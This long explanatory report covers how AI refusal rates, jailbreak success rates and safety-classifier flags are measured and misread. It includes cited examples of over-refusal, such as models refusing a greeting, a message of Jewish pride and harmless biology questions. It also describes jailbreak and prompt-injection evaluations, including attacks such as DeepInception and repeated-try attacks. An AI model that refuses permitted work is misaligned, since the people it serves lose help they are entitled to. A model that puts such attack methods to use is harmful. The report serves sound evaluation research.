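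To check which grader was more reliable, one of the two researchers reviewed 50 XSTest cases on which the graders had reportedly disagreed. According to the published counts, the researcher agreed with Llama in 47 cases and with Qwen in 41, but those counts could not total more than 50 if the graders had disagreed in every case. The audit's over-refusal rates depend much more on the choice of prompts than on the choice of grader, while its harmful compliance rates depend on both.

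### From a test rate to a traffic rate

To estimate how often refusals happen in ordinary use, a reader needs to know how common each type of request is. The rate in traffic is the sum, over all types of request, of each type's share of traffic multiplied by its refusal rate:

rate in traffic = (share of type 1 × rate for type 1) + (share of type 2 × rate for type 2) + …

Suppose a model receives 100,000 harmless requests. Of these, 98% are ordinary, and the model refuses 0.01% of them. The other 2% sound sensitive, and the model refuses 5% of them.

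| Hypothetical traffic | Requests | Refusal rate | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |
| Sensitive-sounding | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.11% | about 110 |

A test set made up only of sensitive-sounding requests would give a rate of 5%, about 45 times the rate in ordinary use. Both figures are correct, but the test would cover only the requests in the second row of the table.

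Concentrating on difficult requests lets testers find refusals with far fewer prompts. In this example, they would need 2,000 sensitive-sounding prompts to find 100 refusals, but about 91,000 prompts drawn at random from traffic. However, they learn nothing about ordinary requests, which are so numerous that even a tiny refusal rate matters. If the model refused 0.1% of ordinary requests instead of 0.01%, the overall rate would rise to about 0.2%, while the test would still give 5%. Adding a small test of ordinary requests would not rule this out, because even if the model answered all of 1,000 ordinary prompts, its true refusal rate on such requests could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

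The calculation also requires each request type's share of traffic, which the developer can usually estimate best. If sensitive-sounding requests made up 4% of traffic instead of 2%, the overall rate would almost double, to 0.21%.

Al Hasan and Biswas used the same kind of weighting to compare refusal rates for prompts about different groups of people. Some groups appear more often in ToxiGen's toxic prompts, which raises their refusal rates even if the model treats every group alike. The researchers recalculated each group's rate as if all groups had the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts. For Llama 3 8B, this changed the rates by at most 1.16 percentage points, so the mix explained only a small part of its refusals.

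### A low average can hide a heavily affected group

An average over all traffic can mislead in the opposite direction, because hardly anyone sends that exact mix of requests. In the example above, the model refuses about one harmless request in 910. For a nurse on an addiction ward, perhaps 60% of requests sound sensitive, and the same formula gives a refusal rate of 3%, or one request in 33. At 20 requests a day, the nurse would get about three refusals in a five-day week. Someone who sent only ordinary requests at the same pace would average one refusal every 500 working days.

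*It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news report on complaints after Fable 5's launch, quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare wrote that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first message of "essentially every session", including one in which the only user input was "hello!". That session contained no project files.

This was one person's account of one fault, but it is compatible with Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions. The weighting formula, which uses the shares and rates of different request types, would not have predicted Famulare's experience, because a greeting would count as an ordinary request in any sensible classification.

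A benchmark's overall refusal rate can also hide problems that affect particular groups. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a message expressing pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

### Estimates from real traffic

Developers can avoid some of these problems by measuring refusals in real traffic, but they still have to decide whose traffic to use. The figure of under 5% of sessions comes from Anthropic's June 9 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A figure published at launch could not yet reflect much public use of the model, so it presumably came from use before the release or from traffic to other models.

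The Fable 5.1 card describes two more detailed attempts, both limited to cybersecurity. For the first, Anthropic sampled conversations about finding software vulnerabilities that were flagged by its monitoring probes (simple automatic detectors). For the second, it sampled a broader mix of cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and a language model identified the purely defensive sessions. Anthropic then compared how much of this defensive work each model's safeguards blocked. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked much less than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

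This is probably closer to everyday experience than a test with invented prompts, because the requests came from real users. But each sample leaves something out:

- The first sample misses any conversation that the probes failed to notice.
- The second comes from users of older models, who may bring different work to Fable 5.1.
- Restricting the second sample to purely defensive sessions removes the mixed cases, in which mistaken blocks may be more common.

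The resulting rates also apply only to one kind of cybersecurity work. To get a rate for all users, Anthropic would need to combine them with rates for every other kind of request.

Outsiders have difficulty checking such estimates because the conversations are private. For the vulnerability sample, Anthropic had a language model grade the conversations and combined the results in a way that protects users' privacy. This is a sensible precaution, but independent researchers cannot read the conversations and judge whether a block was justified. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that everyone who uses Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic can study this material, but it will not include conversations from organizations that cannot accept the condition.

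OpenAI says it continues to monitor the categories in its Production Benchmarks after launch. It also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool, to measure how often Astra acts against its instructions or oversteps its authority. A similar simulation could measure refusals, but requests from a developer's own staff are probably far more often about programming, and far less often about health or homework, than requests from the public.

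Complaints are the only evidence from real use that anyone can collect, but they leave out the users who had no problem. *It blocked us at 'hello'* gives an estimate of 18 to 30 million users worldwide. A safeguard that seriously disrupted the work of just one in 10,000 of them would affect 1,800 to 3,000 people, easily enough to fill a bug tracker. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of complaints whether a problem is rare or common, although a detailed complaint can show what went wrong.

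Refusals also change traffic. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 sessions involve biology and a safeguard blocks all of them and nothing else, a rate of 4%. If half of the biologists switch to another company's model, 20 of the remaining 980 sessions are blocked, and the rate falls to about 2%. The developer could truthfully report that blocks had halved, even though the safeguard still blocked every biology session.

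## How attempts and grading set a jailbreak success rate

Like a refusal rate, a jailbreak success rate depends on the choice of prompts, but it also depends on how many tries the attacker gets and who decides what counts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for meaningfully comparing two such rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

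Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak research often lacks conceptual coherence because it compares success rates that measure different things. A medical equivalent would be calling a new drug better because more of its patients were alive after two years than were alive after three years on the old drug. Enrolling more patients would not fix that comparison. The mismatch is easy to spot in the drug example but hard to detect in jailbreak research, because many papers don't say clearly how they calculated their rates.

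### One try against 392

The paper that introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 0.89 against a version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 0.31 for an established attack known as GCG. But the researchers collected 392 responses per harmful goal for their own attack and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for grading, while they collected only one response per goal for GCG.

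The reasoning that turns a rate per message into a rate per session also shows the effect of extra tries. If each try at a goal succeeds with the same probability, p, and the tries are independent, K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% in ten tries, 60% in 90 and 98% in 392. The published rate for the same attack could therefore be 1% or 98%, depending on how many tries the evaluation allows.

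The formula also assumes that all goals are equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of single tries across 100 goals. If every goal has a 1% chance per try, the attack will succeed on about 60 of them within 90 tries. If the attack always works on one goal and never on the other 99, it will succeed on only one goal within 90 tries. So a reader who knows only the one-try rate can't work out the 90-try rate.

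In Chouldechova and colleagues' runs on Llama 2, the average success rate on a single try stayed near 20% under nearly all settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose under some settings, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of none. They also sent the model 160 supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the studies used different graders, but it suggests that much of that jailbreak's apparent success came from repetition.

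*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar result at an ordinary randomness setting. The researchers put 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three graders counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 50% under their strictest definition of success and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Someone who saw only the one-answer result would have thought the model refused these requests reliably.

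The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. Against another small model, Vicuna, an attack called DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, and an attack called rewriting scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses per request, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%. They had also changed how the rewriting attack searches for a prompt, so the number of responses does not explain the whole reversal.

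### "Harmful" requests that broke no policy

Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment used 160 requests written for the earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories of banned use. Even without a jailbreak, the models in the earlier study answered 31% to 52% of them, and in some categories 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent, so these rates don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

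The category on political activities had the same problem. The earlier study reported that jailbreaks succeeded there more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests and clearly would not for two. They considered the other seven borderline. Answering a permitted question is not a failure, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how well the ban held up. The 83% figure from repeated requests has the same weakness because it comes from the same 160 prompts.

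### How grading errors change the rate

Jailbreak tests produce far too many responses for people to read, so testers usually leave the grading to a program or another model. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its errors affect the result. Let *a* be the true success rate. The grader's true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the published rate will be:

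expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose an attack really succeeds 0.2% of the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In 10,000 responses, the result would look like this:

| Hypothetical test | Responses | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack really succeeded | 20 | 19 |
| Attack really failed | 9,980 | about 100 |
| All | 10,000 | about 119 (1.2%) |

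Suppose 0.2% of jailbreak attempts succeed and the grader is right 99% of the time. The published success rate would be about 1.2%, six times the true rate, and about five out of six reported "successes" would be grading mistakes. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.1%, the published rate would fall only to about 1.1%, which would hide most of the improvement.

A tester can work backwards from the published rate to the true one only with a very precise estimate of the grader's false positive rate. If the false positive rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the same published rate of 1.19% would imply a true rate of about 0.09%, less than half of what a 1% false positive rate implies. At 1.2%, the implied true rate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible.

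Grading errors distort a comparison more when they affect the two sides unequally, as they often do. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which half of all attacks really succeed. A grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports a 46% success rate for one and 60% for the other. This can happen if the grader catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures on the second. A single accuracy figure for the grader would not reveal the problem.

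Grading errors can distort a jailbreak success rate, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. Its automatic grader gave Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 slightly lower scores for resisting jailbreaks than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. The grader tended to pass blunt refusals and fail more tactful ones. When a landlord asked how to turn away certain tenants politely, for example, Opus 4 listed lawful screening criteria and explained fair housing rules, but the grader marked the answer as a successful jailbreak. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. OpenAI's conclusion is more believable because it discounts an advantage for OpenAI's own models.

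OpenAI's choice of score probably increased the effect of the grader's errors, because the score averaged only the worst 10% of attempts, or about 120 of 1,200. If the grader wrongly gave very bad marks to 3% of all attempts, those 36 could make up 30% of the attempts that counted. However, the larger gap between these four models and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remained after the manual check.

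### From 96.0% to 2.7%

Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment shows how much results can differ between graders. They tried eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each combination, or 150 cases per attack. They graded the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier scored responses for risk. A language model, Qwen3, followed written criteria and checked whether the answer was specific and convincing.

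| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource language attack ranked first under keyword matching, at 96.0%, and last under Qwen3, at 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final Vicuna responses that the classifier's scoring step had selected, and 31 merely translated the request back into English. These translations contained no refusal but gave the attacker no help. The 96.0% figure therefore far overstates how often the attack produced harmful help, though this does not prove that 2.7% is right.

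The trained classifier scored the low-resource language attack much higher than Qwen3 did and scored DeepInception much lower, so readers can't adjust for the grader by assuming that one is always stricter. Part of the difference may come from how each procedure handled attacks that produced several responses. Keyword matching counted a success if any response passed, while the classifier graded only one response, which a separate scoring model selected.

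The study also tested only small models, two of them old, and its 50 requests can't represent every kind of harm. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once and did not check Qwen3's grades against independent human labels. Qwen3 also helped prepare some of the attacks, including PAP, which it then ranked first. The study is good evidence that the choice of grader can reverse a ranking, but weak evidence about which of the eight attacks is most effective.

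### How accurate the best graders are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six widely used graders with human labels on two sets of responses. JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions, did best on both sets, with false positive rates of 5.8% on one and 3.9% on the other. JADES's developers had built one of the sets, but it also did best on the one they hadn't built.

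The set on which JADES had a rate of 3.9% contains 330 responses, none of them a plain refusal. People had labeled 73 of these, or 22.1%, as successful jailbreaks. The published percentages imply the following counts for JADES and for JailbreakBench, a grader that gives a single overall verdict:

| | JADES | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes counted, out of 73 | 67 | 55 |
| Failures wrongly counted, out of 257 | 10 | 30 |
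| Success rate it would report | 23.3% | 25.8% |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 85.5% |

Both graders come close to the true rate of 22.1%, partly because their misses and false alarms cancel out. JailbreakBench comes close even though 30 of the 85 successes it reports are wrong. The errors cancel only because successes are fairly common in the set. On responses with no real successes, a grader with a false positive rate of 3.9% would still report a success rate of about 3.9%, higher than many rates developers now publish. The false positive rate might be lower on plain refusals, which are easier to grade. Mu's two sets are in English only, and the human labelers sometimes disagreed.

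A cautious grader can make the opposite mistake by missing real successes. The research nonprofit FAR.AI checked its grader against 600 responses labeled by its staff. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real ones. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. If those error rates held for every attack, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. In biology, where the grader missed 33% of real successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would average only 67%. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, an older model. Even so, its counts are more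 likely to be too low than too high.

Grading errors also add up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a grader has a false positive rate of 1% and an attack gets 50 independent tries at each goal, the grader would credit the attack with 39.5% of its goals even if the attack never worked. A tester who counts the best of many tries therefore needs to check the grader's error rate across the whole set of tries, because an error rate that looks harmless for single responses can account for most of the reported success rate.

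### The model alone or the whole product

Some jailbreak tests measure only the model, and others include the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in public use. OpenAI ran its two main jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra on the model alone. The score on the static test is the share of a fixed set of attack prompts that Astra refused. In the multi-turn test, automated attackers read Astra's answers and changed their approach over several messages. If the attackers get n tries, Astra passes only if every try fails to obtain harmful help, so its score can only stay level or fall as n increases.

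A jailbreak rate measured on the model alone probably overstates how often the same attacks would work against the public product, because classifiers would stop some of them. The rate is still useful because it shows how much protection would remain if the classifiers failed. In their joint exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic likewise relaxed some safeguards outside their models, so those results don't describe what users of Claude or ChatGPT would have seen.

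Results from tests of the whole product have to be read alongside over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Anthropic made the same tradeoff when it gave Fable 5's classifiers a wider safety margin than those of earlier models.

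Success rates also depend heavily on whether the attacker can adapt. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells security products. Cisco reports success rates ranging from 2.19% to 64.91% when the attacker sent a single message, and from 7.89% to 88.30% when the attacker could continue the conversation. The two tests also ranked the models differently, so a buyer can't use the single-message ranking to predict which model would resist attacks best in a long conversation.

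### Tries, people and dollars

Gray Swan usually reports success per attempt. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. A real attacker would not stop after one attempt, so these figures are better for comparing models than for judging whether a determined person would succeed.

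Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, participants made 5.7 million attempts, each a single message, and 157,308 of them (2.8%) worked. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke a model at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

Figures from one contest can look even further apart. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports the results of a Gray Swan contest with 50 AI agents both as a 100% attack success rate and as one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The 100% presumably means that participants broke every agent at least once. A low rate per chat can still represent many working attacks. On Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, also from 2025, the first-place model had an attack success rate of 1.45%,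 or 1,636 successful attacks in 112,513 chats.

OpenAI published a Gray Swan result for Astra on hidden instructions (prompt injection) that allows 15 tries. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one try would work was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the test scenarios were equally hard, these figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per try. The true averages per try are probably somewhat higher, because some scenarios are easier to attack and extra successes on those don't raise the 15-try figure. Comparing Astra's 8.5% with a competitor's one-try rate would repeat the mistake of comparing 392 tries with one.

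FAR.AI reports the result as the average amount an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. To calculate this, Timm and colleagues combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks and ran them through each developer's API.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one at random |
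|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

A dollar cost is easier to understand than a percentage with an unstated number of tries. The ranking is meaningful because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model. But the dollar amounts depend heavily on the attacker. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those an experienced tester put together. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more to run but can work better against well-defended models.

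The UK AI Security Institute measures jailbreaking effort in hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The institute still jailbroke every system it tested, so a success rate with no time limit would have been 100% both before and after, and would not have shown the improvement.

### Confidence intervals and zeros

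OpenAI prints a 95% confidence interval next to each result of its static test. If someone repeated the test many times with new samples and calculated this range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples. If the 150 cases in Nguyen and colleagues' study were independent, the interval for the low-resource language attack would run from about 92% to 98% under keyword matching and from about 1% to 7% under Qwen3. Neither interval reflects the disagreement between the two graders, because each is calculated as if its grader's verdicts were correct.

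A result of zero also needs an interval. Suppose a tester runs 720 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^720. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.4%, so the tester can rule out rates above that with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of runs quickly gives about the same answer.

That calculation treats all 720 runs as separate pieces of evidence, which they may not be if the tester ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again, so the last nine runs of a scenario may add little evidence. If all ten runs of a scenario always agree, the tester has only 72 results, and the upper bound is three divided by 72, or about 4%. The correct upper bound usually lies between these two figures, and a reader can't tell where if the report says only "0 of 720".

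The bound rises further if the grader misses successful attacks. FAR.AI's grader missed 23.6% of them, and at that rate the 0.4% becomes about 0.5% and the 4% becomes more than 5%.

A small upper bound can also leave room for many working attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among its 1,000 random attacks, which means up to about 0.3% of all possible attack combinations could still work. There are more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its result is "not a certificate of safety".

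These bounds hold only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, but attackers look for whatever the tests missed. When OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, neither previously reported hacking jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks produced a working exploit on its benchmark. Four outside firms also found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, using access to the model's private reasoning that outsiders don't have, it found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them and continued testing.

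## What a refusal says about the request

System cards report rates for requests that a tester has already sorted into harmful and harmless. In ordinary use nobody has sorted the requests, so a developer, an employer or an official who wants to know whether a request was harmful sees only that a model refused it.

"The model refuses 99% of harmful requests" and "99% of the requests the model refuses are harmful" sound almost the same, but the first gives the model's sensitivity and the second its predictive value. A model with a sensitivity of 99% can have a predictive value of 99% or 2%, depending on how common harmful requests are.

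### One million requests

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| Hypothetical traffic | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| All | 5,985 | 994,015 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,985 refused requests, 4,995 were harmless, or about 83%. Ten harmful requests got through. Both error rates are low, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so refusing even a small share of them produces more refusals than refusing nearly all of the harmful ones.

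Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With these figures, the result is 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.004995), or about 16.5%. The two terms in brackets are the 990 and 4,995 refusals, each divided by a million.

The next table keeps the same model and changes only the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful.

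| Base rate | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that were right | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 4,950 | 66.7% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 4,995 | 16.5% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 5,000 | 1.9% | 1 |

A balanced test set resembles the first row. Stanford's sample of the benchmark by Cui and colleagues is exactly half toxic, and 44% of the prompts that Röttger and colleagues wrote for XSTest are unsafe. In the research collection behind *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of 6,000 prompts are labeled malicious. On sets like these, sensitivity and predictive value are nearly equal, so anyone who had confused the two would not notice the mistake from the results.

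When harmful requests are rare, the false positive rate affects the predictive value far more than the sensitivity does. If the model in the 0.1% row caught every harmful request, its predictive value would rise only from 16.5% to 16.7%. If it wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%, its predictive value would rise to about 66%.

The calculation should use the false positive rate for ordinary traffic. In the earlier example of mixed traffic, that rate was only 0.11%, compared with 5% for sensitive-sounding requests. With the lower rate, the same sensitivity and a base rate of 0.1%, about 47% of refusals would be correct.

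Some detectors wrongly flag everyday prompts more often than their average suggests. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector, HERALD, that wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven benchmarks. It wrongly flags none in the coding and mathematics sets. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions that is probably closest to everyday use, it wrongly flags between 2.9% and 6.1%, depending on the language model it is built on.

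### How common harmful requests are

No public figure appears to exist for the share of requests to Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini that are harmful. The closest published estimates mostly measure toxic language in collections of real conversations. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, applied two automatic detectors to the users' messages. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of them and another program, Detoxify, flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Counting messages flagged by either tool gives about 10.4%, nearly three times the share flagged by both.

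*ShareChat* (2025) covers conversations from five chatbots and reports toxic user content in 6.8% to 9.7% of them, depending on the detector. The range was roughly 3% to 4% for Perplexity and 11% to 13% for Grok, but Claude had the highest average toxicity score. The percentages are of conversations rather than messages, so they aren't directly comparable with WildChat's.

Toxicity is also a poor stand-in for harm. Detoxify's broadest category covers rude or disrespectful comments, so the tool could flag a homework request that contains an insult and might miss a polite request for help with a chemical weapon. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), another collection of a million conversations, includes examples of hateful and violent messages that OpenAI's tool failed to flag.

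Refusal rates also vary with the source of the conversations. Those in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from public sites where people try out and compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that adversarial and explicit prompts are concentrated early in these sessions. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M are refusals, compared with fewer than 1% in WildChat. Since the detectors flagged far more than 1% of WildChat's messages, the models must have answered most of the flagged ones. The older models may have had weak safeguards, but many of the messages were probably crude without asking for anything dangerous.

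False alarms inflate any automatic count of a rare problem, including the counts from jailbreak graders. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and a detector catches nearly all of them but also wrongly flags 1.2% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 1.3% of all requests, which is 13 times the true share of harmful requests.

Fortune reported that Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That forecast includes any requests the safeguard would affect by mistake, so it is not a count of harmful requests either.

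In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic had a Claude model rate a random sample of Claude.ai conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning each one looked. It then grouped the conversations by topic and compared the ratings with how often its safety classifiers had flagged each group. The correlation was 0.71. Topics with many flags but low ratings pointed to likely false positives, and topics with high ratings but few flags pointed to likely misses. This is a good way to find where classifiers go wrong, although it treats the Claude model's ratings as correct. A correlation across topics also doesn't give the share of requests that are harmful.

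A developer could estimate the predictive value of a refusal without knowing the base rate, by having people read a random sample of refused requests. With a sample of 1,000, the margin of error would be at most about three percentage points. Harmful requests that the model answered are much harder to find. In the million-request example, there are ten among 994,015 answered requests, so a reviewer reading at random would find about one in every 99,000.

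### Treating a flag as evidence about a user

In that example, a refusal raises the probability that a request is harmful from 0.1% to 16.5%, but most refusals are still mistakes. An employer who investigated everyone behind a refused request would find that the request was harmless about five times out of six.

How much readers can infer from a block depends on which requests the safeguard blocks. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguard blocked almost all biology queries, stopping harmful and harmless ones at nearly the same rate. Readers could infer from a block that a question was about biology, but a blocked question was about as likely to be harmful as biology questions in general.

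In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Its July 2026 account of Fable 5's classifiers sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's network by breaking into it | Block, until access controls improve |
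| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, apart from mistakes within the safety margin |

Breaking into a network with the owner's permission is a normal part of a security professional's job. Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and with what authorization, neither of which a classifier can reliably determine from a prompt. Blocking such a request can therefore be correct under Anthropic's policy even though the user did nothing wrong. The share of flagged requests that fall in a forbidden category may be much higher than the share of flagged users with bad intentions.

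Anthropic runs a verification program that gives qualifying security professionals access with fewer blocks, so the same request can be flagged on one account and answered on another. SC Media reported complaints that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, flagged ordinary software development, structural biology and security teaching material as high-risk.

Repeated flags on one user are weaker evidence of harm than they seem, because wrongful refusals cluster by subject. In the million-request example, a refusal is 198 times as likely for a harmful request as for a harmless one (99% against 0.5%). If one user in 1,000 sent only harmful requests and the rest sent none, two refusals in a row would raise the probability that a user was sending harmful requests to about 98%, provided the refusals were independent evidence. But the second refusal often has the same innocent cause as the first, so a virologist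 may be flagged dozens of times in a month.

Heavy use also produces flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors generated those exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, while the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.5% would have wrongly flagged up to about 665,000 exchanges, or 13 per contractor on average, so a rule that treated anyone with a flag as a suspect would have been useless.

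The meaning of a flag also changes when the developer updates the classifier. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks on Fable 5 had involved harmful requests, and all 50 remained after Anthropic cut these fallbacks by 85% in August. Only 150 fallbacks would be left, so the share involving harmful requests would have risen from 5% to 33%. The stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 would tend to lower the share of cybersecurity flags that involve harmful requests, unless it also caught more of those requests. Someone reading an old log would need to know which version of the classifier produced each flag.

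A safeguard with a low predictive value can still be worth using. Interrupting five harmless requests to stop one harmful one may be justified if the harm is severe and the interrupted users only get an answer from a weaker model. The same ratio would be unacceptable if each flag led to a closed account or a call to the police.

### One score for both errors

Most people comparing models would rather use a single score than study two error rates for each one. A score that covers both errors also removes the advantage a model would get from refusing everything. Scale Labs, which publishes the FORTRESS test of national security and public safety risks, argues that safety evaluations rarely balance resistance to misuse against usefulness, and that over-refusal tests are often separate from jailbreak tests.

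Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on December 1. The Index draws on five sets of tests, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench and a new set of common jailbreak techniques. It averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to refusals. Artificial Analysis says it does this because the kinds of harm it tests are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. The Index leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

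The choice of weights can change which model ranks first. The table compares two invented models and a program that refuses everything. The 75% weight is only an illustration.

| | Careful model | Open model | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Harmless requests answered | 80% | 97% | 0% |
| Average, equal weights | 89.5 | **93.5** | 50 |
| Average, 75% weight on refusals | **94.3** | 91.8 | 75 |
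| Harmonic mean | 88.5 | **93.4** | 0 |

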